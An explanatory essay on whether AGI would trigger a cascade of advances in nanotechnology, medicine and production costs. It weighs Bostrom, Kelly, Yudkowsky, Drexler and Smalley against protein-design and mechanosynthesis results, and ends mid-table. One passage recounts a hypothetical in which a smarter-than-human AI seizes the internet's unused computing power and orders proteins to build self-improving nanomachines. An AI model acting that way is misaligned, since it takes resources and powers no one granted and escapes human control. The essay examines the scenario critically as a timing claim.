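# Would artificial general intelligence set off a cascade of advances in nanotechnology, medicine and production costs?

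## The claim, and the arithmetic of a speed-up

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that could do essentially all the intellectual work people do, including research, at expert level or better. Many writers expect such a system to speed up every other technology. Some also make the cascade claim, that each advance would make the next one quicker or cheaper. For example, better computers would help engineers build molecular machines, and those machines would lower the price of goods and help doctors cure diseases. The usual objection is that research takes more than thought. Somebody has to grow the cells, build the instrument and follow the patients, and all of that takes time.

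The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave the claim its classic form in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He argues that it would do research better than any human, and possibly better than all humans together, so progress "in all other fields will be accelerated". He thinks the first superintelligence would probably be quick to develop any technology that people can already foresee. His main example is mature molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build products by putting molecules exactly where a design specifies. He lists eight applications of it, including very powerful computers, space travel and the "elimination of aging and disease". He later adds that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms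 and molecules) could also eliminate poverty and environmental destruction.

Superintelligence is a stronger notion than AGI, but Bostrom suspects that the gap between them would be short, "perhaps a matter of days rather than years". He calls his treatment a "cartoonish sketch" and gives no durations for anything on the list. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) restate the claim more cautiously in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They write only that faster progress in machine intelligence "might drive other forms of technological progress", with medicine, transport and energy among their examples, though they also think economic growth could plausibly rise by several orders of magnitude. They assume superintelligence, without arguing that it is coming, and ask what would follow. The cases below likewise start from the assumption that AGI exists.

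The idea is older than 2003. The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, imagined a machine that could design a better machine, after which "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines". In 1965 he called this process an "intelligence explosion". K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) added molecular manufacturing, and Bostrom cites it for his list. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that progress would be "much more rapid" once greater-than-human intelligence drove it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, combined these ideas, predicting that machines would improve their own designs in a feedback cycle, that molecular circuits would make them faster, and that microscopic robots in the body would reverse ageing.

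### Three links

The cascade claim contains three smaller claims, and any one of them could be false while the others are true.

1. The labour link: AGI multiplies the amount of research work the world can do.
2. The discovery link: more research work yields new technologies quickly.
3. The feedback link: the new technologies speed up or cheapen one another, and research itself.

The case for the labour link is that artificial minds are software and can be copied. Bostrom points out that once the first one exists, another copy costs next to nothing, "hardware aside". Hardware is a big exception, since every copy needs a computer to run on and electricity to run it. Research labour may also not add up well. *Superintelligence 5*, a post on the forms superintelligence might take, describes companies, governments and academic fields as slow-moving compared with the people in them. A million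 copies of a good researcher might be worth much less than a million times one researcher. Kurzweil would reply that people work together badly because they share knowledge through language, which is slow, whereas machines could pass skills and memories to each other directly. He may well be right, and the labour link is probably the safest of the three if we assume AGI.

Most of the disagreement is about the discovery link. The writer Kevin Kelly coined "thinkism" for the belief that thought alone is enough to complete research, while Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has forecast that AI could fit roughly a century of progress in biology into ten years. They disagree about how much of research consists of waiting, and whether anyone can avoid it.

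Bostrom's 2003 paper already contains a feedback loop, though he does not dwell on it. Superintelligence develops molecular manufacturing, which yields very powerful computers, which then support a more advanced superintelligence. Eliminating disease would be a great benefit, but it would not obviously feed back into the loop by making computers faster. The Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* gives a more modest example of feedback, in which progress in materials advances spaceflight. Today's rockets drop boosters and tanks on the way up to shed weight, and stronger, lighter materials would let a spacecraft reach space in one piece. Economists who model growth study a related loop, in which machines produce more machines.

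Only the feedback link makes a cascade. Suppose the labour and discovery links hold but the feedback link fails, and a project that used to take ten years now takes four. Later ten-year projects would also take four years each, so research would be much faster but would not keep accelerating. If each finished project instead halved the time the next one needed, the projects would take four years, two years, one year, six months and so on, and any number of them would fit inside eight years.

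The halving is an invented figure, and a cascade requires it to keep happening. If it stops after one round, every later project takes two years, which is again a one-time acceleration, though a bigger one. Progress in one field must also speed up progress in another. If AI speeds up both chemistry and medicine, but advances in chemistry don't help medicine, there are two accelerations with a common cause and no cascade.

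### The ceiling on a speed-up

How fast could a single project go? Divide its duration into two parts. Compressible time is whatever shrinks when researchers think faster or better, such as the time they spend reading, calculating, designing and deciding what to try. Fixed time is the part that more intelligence cannot shorten, such as the growth of a cell or the follow-up of a patient. Then:

new duration = compressible time ÷ speed-up + fixed time

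As the speed-up grows, the compressible part shrinks towards nothing and the fixed part stays where it was. So there is a ceiling:

greatest possible speed-up = old duration ÷ fixed time

Take a toy project of ten years, six of them compressible and four of them fixed.

| Speed-up of the thinking | New duration | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 years | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 4.6 years | 2.2 times |
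| 100 times | 4.06 years | 2.5 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 4 years and 3 minutes | 2.5 times |

The project can go at most 2.5 times faster, however clever the researcher is. A tenfold speed-up in thinking already cuts the project to 4.6 years, and raising that to a millionfold saves only another seven months. An AGI of ordinary expert ability working ten times as fast as a person would therefore finish a project like this one almost as soon as a far more capable AGI.

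Computer engineers call this result Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a twentieth of a program's running time goes on steps that cannot be split among processors, adding processors can make the program at most 20 times faster.

We can apply the formula to one of the more famous predictions. Kurzweil imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent than today's and work a million times faster, and he concludes that "an hour would result in a century of progress". A million hours is about 114 years, so his arithmetic is right if only the speed of thought matters, which assumes that the fixed time in a century of science is zero. If each century includes even one year of unavoidable waiting, the hour becomes a year and an hour.

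A century of progress in a year would still be a hundred times today's pace. The formula can support optimism or scepticism, depending on how much of a project's time is fixed. The maximum speed-up is 100 times when the fixed share is 1% and 2.5 times when it is 40%, so people should be arguing about the size of that share. Bostrom's modest claim, that other fields would accelerate, is nearly certain to be true given superintelligence, because practically every field involves some thinking that could be compressed. The stronger claim in his abstract, "explosive progress in all scientific and technological fields", requires the fixed share to be small in all of them.

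A good objection to this calculation is that it may be possible to shorten the time it treats as fixed. Vinge draws an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, because a new trait is tested only as generations of animals live and die with it. People can imagine what would happen instead, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expects machines that simulate at much higher speeds to gain a similar advantage over people. On this view, much laboratory time is needed only because researchers can't predict the result, and a researcher who could predict it by computer simulation would skip the experiment.

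The formula allows for this objection. A test that simulation can replace belongs with the compressible part of the project. If two of the toy project's four fixed years were tests of that sort, the ceiling would double to 5, which is more than any amount of faster thinking could achieve if all four years stayed fixed. A researcher might also find a different route to the same goal that involves less waiting. So a ceiling applies only to a project done in a certain way, and anyone who quotes one should be ready to explain why there is no other way. But the objection doesn't settle the matter in general. People's "what ifs" work because somebody earlier learned from the world how the relevant things behave, and a simulation of a cell or a crystal needs the same kind of knowledge. Where that knowledge is missing, someone has to do experiments to get it, and then more to check the simulation.

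The formula slightly overstates the speed-up because it adds up thinking and waiting time as if they never overlapped. Scientists do much of their thinking while the cells grow, and speeding up that thinking saves no time.

### Experiments side by side and experiments in sequence

The fixed time in a project depends on how long each experiment takes and how many experiments have to wait for an earlier result. Suppose that a cell culture experiment takes two weeks. A laboratory can test a thousand compounds in two weeks by setting up a thousand dishes on the same day. Improving one compound over 26 rounds, with each new version based on the last result, takes a year, and adding dishes or researchers will not shorten it.

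Copies of an AGI with enough robots would therefore most speed up work that can be done in parallel, though the gain would still depend on the task. *Superintelligence 5* mentions work that ten people would finish only a bit sooner than one, depending on how much they differ in performance and whether they find a clever way to complement each other.

Better thinking can also shorten a sequence. A researcher who learned more from every result might need ten rounds where others need 26, and would finish in twenty weeks even though each round still took two. This is an important kind of return to intelligence (how much faster or better a task gets when more or cleverer thinking goes into it), and people can easily miss it if they picture AGI only as a faster version of the same scientist.

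The laboratory's other option is to run every experiment it might need at the same time, instead of waiting for each result. If every round has ten possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment, then four rounds done in advance take 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 experiments instead of four, and the answer arrives in two weeks instead of eight. That might be worth the money if the experiments use cheap dishes, but it is out of the question if they use rockets. Sometimes it is also impossible because the next experiment needs the physical product of the last one. For example, a laboratory can't study a mouse's grandchildren before the mouse has had children.

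The cost and length of a single attempt therefore matter a great deal. Foresight Institute contrasts software with spaceflight, where trying a new idea takes years or even decades and progress slows "to a crawl". AGI would probably transform software first and spaceflight a good deal later, even if it were equally good at both.

Medicine also has sequences, including some of the slowest. To make a new drug, researchers usually choose a target, most often a protein involved in the disease, then find or design a molecule that acts on it and test that molecule in cells and animals. Trials in people follow in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose, usually in a small group. Phase 2 tests for early signs of an effect in patients, and phase 3 is meant to prove the effect on a large scale. A regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration in the United States, then reviews the evidence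 and decides whether to approve the drug.

Within a phase, doctors can treat many patients at once, so a well-organised trial with plenty of volunteers can fill its places quickly. The phases mostly run in sequence, because doctors need the safe dose from phase 1 before they can look for an effect in phase 2. If a drug is supposed to prevent fractures over three years, doctors have to follow patients for three years, unless there is an earlier sign of its effect that they and regulators have good reason to trust.

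## Proteins ordered by post: a proposed fast route to nanotechnology

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Some are machines in a fairly literal sense. Kinesin, for example, carries cargo through nerve cells by walking along fibres at up to 200 steps a second. If engineers could design such molecules freely, they might build nanotechnology out of them. Commercial laboratories already make proteins to order, so engineers would not need a new kind of factory for the first parts.

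The Singularity Institute, a California research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out a timetable for this idea, which Kevin Kelly quotes in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog, The Technium. In this scenario, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours. In a few more hours it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins, working out which shape a new chain of amino acids will take. It e-mails rush orders to a dozen laboratories, and within two days a courier delivers a set of proteins. Once mixed, they assemble themselves into a device that responds to sound and "can build more advanced nanotechnology".

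This scenario is a very pure form of the cascade claim. The thinking takes hours, the only fixed delay is two days for synthesis and delivery, and the first product of the research builds the next one.

### How the scenario changed

The timetable came from *Why Work Toward the Singularity*, an Institute essay that LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* lists among the works of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute. Yudkowsky (2006) described a slower version in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). In that version, the first proteins form only a very primitive system that works in water and accepts instructions from outside. This system builds a somewhat better one, which then builds a better one again. He guesses that this might take about a week once the AI can solve protein folding.

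He says openly that he made the story up, and that a mind running a million times faster than his would have some 19,000 years of thinking time in that week to find something better. He claims only that some fast route exists, so proving that these particular proteins would never assemble would not refute him. That makes his position more reasonable than the two-day timetable, but also much harder to test.

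Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* describes the route without the earlier timings in hours and days. In the passage, quoted in a critical reply called *Contra EY*, proteins form a "first-stage nanofactory" that builds the real machinery out of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a very powerful AI could do.

The latest version appears in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They write that inventing nanotechnology "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that they don't expect the testing to take very long. They call this their best guess and say the book's argument doesn't depend on it. They give no specific timescale.

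### Kelly's objection

Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, knows of nothing that would prevent people from building a machine as clever as themselves. He thinks a cleverer one is probably possible too, perhaps long before 2045. But he says that if such an AI appeared on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with work. He cites a sentence from the Institute's essay, which claims that even humans could probably solve the remaining difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think about them. Kelly replies that hundreds of years of thought without experiments would not tell anyone how a cell ages. He calls the belief that thought alone would be enough "thinkism".

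Part of his objection is that the necessary data is missing. Even the cleverest reader couldn't work out how the human body functions by reading all the scientific literature, because it doesn't contain enough information. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Thinking about what the results might be can't replace building the apparatus and collecting them.

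Experiments on living things are also slow, taking days, months or years, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own rate. Kelly expects a goal like immortality to take many generations of experiments on organisms before anyone tries it in people.

He also anticipates the reply that a fast computer could simulate the cell instead. He agrees that people will build such simulations and run them much faster than real cells work. But scientists must check a simulation against real cells, and those experiments can go only as fast as the cells do.

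Kelly hopes AI will significantly accelerate science, and he expects an AI to ask questions that no human would. But he denies that discoveries would come within a day or a year of the AI's arrival. A tenfold acceleration, with the first big results after five years, would be consistent with his essay.

His examples are also harder than the scenario he is attacking. Ageing takes decades and fusion needs enormous machines, but many small proteins fold in less than a second, and a laboratory can usually find out within days or weeks whether a new one has folded and binds to its target. The slow metabolism of a cell has little to do with that. His objection about data does apply. An AI must correctly predict how a set of proteins that nobody has ever made will interact if its first order is to produce a working device.

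### Can better thinking replace experiments?

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, divides the dispute into two questions: how much evidence a mind needs to reach a conclusion, and whether anyone can collect evidence faster.

As evidence, it lists inventions that people could have made much earlier. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody saw a cell through one until the seventeenth century. A cleverer civilisation might have combined the pieces sooner, and a cleverer mind might find similar combinations in today's science. This is quite likely true. However, the list includes only inventions that somebody eventually made, so it doesn't show whether we already have the pieces of a protein nanofactory or are missing half of them.

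The same essay suggests that a good mind needs surprisingly little data, citing an experiment in which half of the participants recognised Napoleon from a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, about 168 bits of information. But a small amount of new data is this useful only to someone who already has a large amount of old data. The participants must have known Napoleon's face from paintings and books. The 168 bits were enough to pick him out from the faces they knew, but would have been useless to someone who had never seen him.

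*Think Twice* proposes speeding up research by running experiments faster, on less material, in parallel, and in a better order. One robotic system tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. The essay also raises the possibility that a more intelligent researcher could learn from ten experiments what another would learn from a thousand. As a historical example, it cites the Second World War, when it estimates, from intuition, that innovation ran three or four times faster than before. Even if that estimate is right, a thirty-year project sped up by the same amount would still take seven to ten years.

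Its answer on simulation is better. The essay agrees that real experiments are necessary to verify a model, but once researchers have verified a model, they can use it millions of times without repeating the experiments. Kelly is right that verification takes calendar time, but he doesn't mention that most of that time is spent at the start.

Yudkowsky and Soares develop the argument further in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another supplement to their book. They first concede that a civilisation that thought a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, because some steps take a fixed amount of time.

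They then argue that the limit is less strict than it seems, because a researcher can replace some experiments with thinking. Sometimes old observations already contain the answer. Sometimes a quicker test is just as reliable, or a batch of quick, unreliable tests is together as good as one slow one. A researcher with a great deal of thinking time can also run many complicated tests at once and separate the results afterwards, or skip the test and build a device that would work under any of the ten most likely hypotheses.

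They imagine a civilisation of brilliant people thinking at 10,000 times human speed. Each of them would live through more than 380 years during a two-week experiment. It is hard to believe that such people would choose the next experiment as carelessly as a human laboratory sometimes does. Engineers already plan more carefully when tests are expensive. They release software half-finished and fix it afterwards, but they design a space probe very carefully and pack as many instruments into it as they can.

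The historical evidence is less convincing. One example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year plan and mapped most of the genome in its last two years, using improved methods and equipment. People did find a bottleneck and remove it, but this took them more than a decade, and it's unclear how much of that time they spent thinking and how much they spent building and testing equipment.

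Their other main example is Einstein. Astronomers tested general relativity on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, but a careful physicist could have accepted it earlier, because it explained a feature of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. The existing data were enough to support the theory, although astronomers had spent generations collecting them. Proteins may not be similar, because a planet's orbit depends on a handful of quantities, whereas a designed protein has thousands of atoms, and small errors about how they attract one another can ruin the design.

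*Contra EY* makes the opposite prediction, that an AGI would need at least 30 years before robots could take over the physical work that people do for it. It bases this on how long earlier technologies took, such as 27 years from the Wright brothers' first efforts to mass-produced aeroplanes, and 36 years from the first synthetic messenger RNA to a mass-produced vaccine. These examples are useful reminders that a prototype can be far from a mass-produced product. But the essay treats the durations as fixed, even though they include years when people lacked money, interest or good ideas, and an AGI might eliminate much of that delay.

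So neither side says how many experiments it would take to get from today's knowledge to a working nanofactory, and the whole disagreement depends on that number. If one round of making and testing proteins takes two weeks and the rounds must run in sequence, five rounds take ten weeks, fifty take about two years and five hundred take nineteen years. Yudkowsky and Soares give no reason to expect five rounds, nor does Kelly give one to expect five hundred. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes that somebody work out how much sooner a large number of AIs would bring nanotechnology, both at human speed and at a hundred times human speed. It describes an analysis of solar power as the only public example of this kind of work that came to mind.

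### What has happened since

The scenario is a chain of separate steps, and some of them have come true without any AGI.

| Step | Time in the two-day version | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how a protein folds | A few hours | Largely solved in 2020 for single proteins |
| Design proteins for a chosen job | Part of the same few hours | Often works for binding, with many failures |
| Order the proteins and receive them | Two days | An ordinary service; about two weeks with testing |
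| Parts form a device that takes instructions | On mixing | Simple moving assemblies, no such device |
| The device builds better devices | No figure | No publicly known example |

Yudkowsky was right that AI could predict how proteins fold. He recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could do this without planet-sized computers. In 2020 the AI company DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have not yet published. AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, which for many proteins is about as accurate as a laboratory measurement. DeepMind took several years rather than the few hours in the scenario, but it succeeded with an AI of very narrow abilities running on ordinary computers.

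Kelly was also partly right, because AlphaFold could not have done without the kind of data that he said thinking could not replace. It learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment over about half a century. DeepMind did not have to wait for these data because they already existed. How quickly AI could solve other problems may depend heavily on whether similar collections exist for them. There is none for designed molecular machines, because hardly anyone has made such a machine.

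*Contra EY* objected that AlphaFold gave only one stable structure per protein and could not handle several proteins together, or proteins with other molecules attached. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs removed much of that limitation in 2024 with AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with one another and with DNA and small molecules. But it still predicts static structures, and a machine has to move, so its designer must know the shapes it passes through as well as its resting shape.

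Protein design reverses the prediction problem, because the designer starts with a job and looks for a chain that will do it. Most measured success rates are for binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target. In *Design of protein-binding proteins from the target structure alone* (2022), Longxing Cao and colleagues tested tens of thousands of designs for each target, and far fewer than 1% worked. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023), Joseph Watson and colleagues tested 95 designs for each of five targets and reported an overall success rate of 19%.

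Results from 2025 were better still. In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported success rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the target, so a laboratory would need to test one to ten designs, on average, to find one that works. Antibodies, which grip their targets with flexible loops, are harder to design. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*, the company Chai Discovery reported a 16% hit rate for its own software. It tested at most 20 designs against each of 52 targets, found at least one binder for half of the targets, and went from design to laboratory result in under two weeks.

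Here one advance led to another. BindCraft designs new proteins using AlphaFold 2, a program for predicting protein structures. Within about three years, the number of designs a laboratory had to make for one success fell from thousands to, in good cases, a handful. Better software replaced experiments, much as Yudkowsky and Soares say it can. But this was one piece of software contributing to another, and laboratories still tested the results.

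If every antibody design had an independent 16% chance of working, 20 designs would give at least one success for about 97% of targets. Chai found a working design for 50%, so the failures evidently cluster, with some targets yielding several binders and others none. For the difficult targets, ordering more designs of the same kind may not help much, and a designer needs either a new idea or new data.

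Suppose that a simple molecular device needs twelve different designed parts, and that the AI has a 50% chance of getting each part right in a single order. The chance of getting all twelve right is 1 in 4,096. At 90% per part it is 28%, and at 99% it is 89%. To make a device that works on the first delivery, the AI would therefore need to be far more reliable than designers have been with antibodies. But if it could keep ordering, and each order solved half of the parts still missing, about five orders would be enough. At two weeks per order, that would take ten weeks, which is much longer than the two-day scenario allows but would still be a remarkable achievement.

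This toy calculation favours the scenario because it assumes that the laboratory can test each part separately to find which ones have failed, and because it ignores the clustering just described. A more serious problem is that a binder only has to hold on to something, while a part of a machine that builds things has to pick up the right piece, move it and release it at the right moment, thousands of times and on instruction.

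Protein designers have started work on moving parts. In *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies* (2022), Alexis Courbet and colleagues designed protein axles that sit inside protein rings. Microscope images showed the parts in several rotational positions relative to each other, as expected if the axles can turn. No fuel drove the turning, and the assemblies did not make anything.

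No laboratory is publicly known to have designed a protein machine that builds other machines, so the last step of the scenario, which would make it a cascade, remains untested. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a programmable molecular factory is the ribosome, which assembles proteins in every living cell. They think an AI could use ribosomes to make proteins that handle other materials, then use those proteins to make smaller and more precise tools, until it could move individual atoms into place.

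## Building with single atoms: Drexler's molecular manufacturing and the laboratory record

Molecular manufacturing, Bostrom's main example, is mostly the idea of Drexler, an engineer inspired by a 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman. In *Engines of Creation* he imagined "assemblers", devices with tiny programmable arms that would carry small reactive molecules to the exact spots where they should bond, a process called mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random, and the chemist looks for conditions in which most of them react as intended.

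In his second book, *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler works out the engineering. The gears, bearings and arms are made of diamond or something similarly stiff, because heat makes everything at this scale jitter and a floppy arm would miss its target. By then Drexler had also dropped the idea of assemblers that roam about on their own. In letters published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), he describes a factory that would fit on a desk. Its smallest devices would join molecules into parts, and larger devices would join those into bigger parts, with conveyors carrying them from stage to stage. The finished product would be large enough for a person to pick up and could be another factory.

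Small machines would be fast. An arm a million times shorter than an ordinary robot's, moving its hand at the same speed, finishes each stroke in a millionth of the time. A kilogram of such arms could therefore handle a million times as much material per second as a kilogram of ordinary ones. Drexler expects about a million reactions a second at each working site, a figure he derives from theory.

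*Engines of Creation* also describes how assemblers could copy themselves. An assembler of about a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second would copy itself in 1,000 seconds. Each machine would then build another, and after ten hours there would be more than 68 billion of them.

The reason to expect low prices from nanofactories is that they could copy themselves. The price of a manufactured product includes a share of the cost of the factory and its workers' wages. A factory that built more factories and ran itself would remove most of both, as would ordinary robot factories that built more robot factories. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* lists the inputs a nanofactory would still need, which are a simple feedstock such as natural gas or propane, electricity, and a way to cool the machine. The Collaboration, a group around the researchers Robert Freitas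 and Ralph Merkle, concludes that manufacturing could become extremely cheap. Land, energy and rare elements would still cost money, though, and so would the designs unless an AGI supplied them.

Writers often place molecular manufacturing between AGI and the other advances because an AGI by itself produces designs, which somebody has to turn into objects. A machine that could build almost anything from a design would make medical robots small enough to work inside a cell, cheap household goods and the faster computers in Bostrom's loop. It would also make laboratory instruments, which would reduce research delays caused by a lack of equipment. If molecular manufacturing worked as Drexler describes, the feedback link of the cascade would follow almost automatically.

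### The argument from biology

The best reason to think such machines are possible is the ribosome, which follows instructions in a strand of RNA to join amino acids in a specific order. In bacteria it joins up to about 20 a second, with roughly one mistake in every few thousand. Bacteria also copy themselves, some in about twenty minutes. So the laws of physics allow molecular machines that build to instructions and machines that reproduce.

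Drexler also claims that engineers could do the same with much stronger materials. Strong covalent bonds join the atoms within a protein chain, but the forces that hold the chain in its folded shape are weak. The net energy that keeps a typical protein folded is less than the energy needed to break one carbon–carbon bond. Strong bonds run through diamond in every direction, so a diamond machine could be far stiffer and survive heat that would ruin a protein.

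But the weakness of those forces is also part of why proteins are so easy to make. A folding chain can correct mistakes by partly unfolding and refolding many times, so nobody has to put its parts in place. A carbon atom that forms a strong bond in the wrong position, however, tends to stay there. Biology shows that programmable construction works with soft materials in water, but for stiff materials, engineers would need another way to avoid or correct mistakes.

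### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought no such way existed. *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, his 2001 article in *Scientific American*, opens with the question of how soon we would see Drexler's robots and the answer "never".

In his article, Smalley concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are impossible because of two problems he called fundamental. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, and he assumed that an assembler would need a separate manipulator for each. Because the manipulators are also made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit around the reaction. They would also be too sticky, because their atoms would bond to the atom they were carrying and the machine would often be unable to release it in the right spot.

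Freitas and Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that these objections apply to mechanosynthesis, not to replication. Bacteria replicate without using mechanical fingers to place atoms.

Drexler himself replied that he had never proposed fingers. An assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule, much as an enzyme does, and the molecule's atoms would stay together because they are already bonded. Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from and how they could work without water. He thought a machine confined to water could make little beyond the materials of living things, and certainly not steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his factory contained no enzymes. If two molecules reacted wrongly, the engineer would change their positions, use different molecules or choose another product.

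In his last letter Smalley compared chemistry to love, which you cannot produce by pushing a boy and a girl together. He argued that if a robot arm forces two molecules together, they will react, but usually not in the way you want. He wrote that the reactions that work reliably under mechanical control would make "a very, very short list".

Drexler won the argument about fat fingers because Smalley was objecting to a machine that Drexler hadn't proposed. Smalley was also wrong that enzymes work only in water. In the 1980s Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov had shown that some work in nearly dry organic solvents. But the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, overstated Smalley's concession when it reported that he now accepted assemblers with enzyme-like tools. He accepted that such tools could do precise chemistry, but argued that an assembler using them could work only in water.

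The stickiness problem is real, though it isn't a law of nature. A tool has to bond to its cargo strongly enough to carry it and weakly enough to release it. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then tearing your hand away. The brick stays on the wall only if the glue there is stronger than the glue on your hand, and the relative strength of the corresponding bonds differs from one pair of molecules to the next. The disagreement is therefore about how long Smalley's list is, which only experiments can settle.

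### From xenon letters to carbon chains

The main instrument for these experiments is the scanning tunnelling microscope. It moves a sharp needle less than a billionth of a metre above a surface and measures the tiny electric current between them. A computer turns changes in the current or the needle's height into an image that shows single atoms. The needle can also move atoms. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported spelling the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms on nickel, at about 4 degrees above absolute zero (−269 °C).

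Xenon atoms only rest on the metal, so nobody had built anything solid. Later experimenters learned to break and make chemical bonds. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the needle removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and a gas then reacts only at the bare spots. Physicists have used this method to make transistors that depend on a single atom. Other teams used atomic force microscopes, which measure the force on the needle instead of a current, to move silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. In 2008, Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues swapped atoms between the needle's tip and a surface at room temperature.

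Diamond was much harder. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had criticised the plans for diamond mechanosynthesis in 2004, partly because he knew how often a molecule sticks to the needle and ruins the experiment. He agreed to try it anyway, and his team, the only experimental one in the Nanofactory Collaboration, began work in 2008. Moriarty told titotal that after ten months his team had only a few blurry images of a diamond surface, so they never got as far as placing an atom.

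Diamond was difficult to work with, mostly for practical reasons. On silicon, a researcher can repair a damaged needle by pressing it gently into the surface or applying a voltage pulse. Diamond is too hard for that, so Moriarty's team had to move the needle to a piece of metal, restore it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare, whereas silicon needs little more than heating to about 1,200 °C. The team moved to silicon and built a switch that the needle could flip by mechanical force. The Collaboration had planned to master programmable, parallel assembly by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030, but it seems to have ended in the early 2010s.

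In a September 2023 essay, titotal described the field as fairly dead and wrote that depositing even one pair of carbon atoms had turned out to be too hard. This is no longer true, at least on silicon. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with money from the Canadian government and a banknote printer, has since reported depositing such pairs many times. Its researchers include Freitas and Merkle.

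CBN's method swaps the usual roles of needle and surface. The researchers scatter upright molecules over a silicon wafer and hold a silicon chip with a flat, clean tip above them. Because each molecule is much sharper than the tip, scanning the chip over it produces an image of the tip, which becomes the building site. Knowing the molecule's structure in advance removes the uncertainty about the needle's state that had troubled earlier experiments. Each molecule is a rigid cage with three legs and carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine cap.

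To place a carbon pair, the researchers find a suitable molecule and remove its iodine with a voltage, which makes the carbon reactive. They line the molecule up with the chosen spot and set the voltage to zero. Then they bring the two sides together, pull them apart and take a new image. If nothing has changed, they repeat the approach 50 trillionths of a metre deeper. Each molecule delivers only one pair, so they use a new molecule for the next.

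Barrera and colleagues began with a simpler task, removing single hydrogen atoms at 4.4 K, and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues then placed carbon pairs on spots from which they had removed the hydrogen (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). They succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%, and made an X out of nine pairs. They also attached new carbon to carbon already on the surface, making chains of four atoms. One eight-atom structure took four steps with success rates between 84% and 97%, so a full attempt has about a 70% chance of working.

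The surface turns out to matter as much as the tool. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same molecule on bare silicon, and it left its carbon behind only 54% of the time. Often it pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then designed a molecule for removing silicon, with a carbon atom in place of the germanium atom in its cage and with shorter legs. It removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials, 63 of them at 4 K and 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. (A true failure rate of about 2% could still produce a run like that.)

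These results are the best evidence so far against Smalley. The reactions involve strong bonds and take place in a vacuum, without enzymes or water, and the tool usually releases its cargo when intended. But the reactions demonstrated so far are limited to removing hydrogen and silicon and adding carbon pairs, on one kind of surface and at very low temperatures. The results also come from a single company with patents to protect, and Blue and colleagues have not made their data public. The researchers identify each product mainly by comparing its image with simulated ones. Replication by an independent laboratory would be more convincing than a fourth paper from the Ottawa company.

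### How long would a speck take?

The table gives the time that one machine would need to build a nanogram, a billionth of a gram, of its material. A nanogram of diamond would form a cube about 7 thousandths of a millimetre wide, roughly the width of a red blood cell, and would contain some 50 trillion carbon atoms. Only the ribosome's speed is a measurement. The microscope's speed is an assumption, and probably a generous one, because the researchers take a new image after every approach.

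| Machine | Speed | Time for one nanogram |
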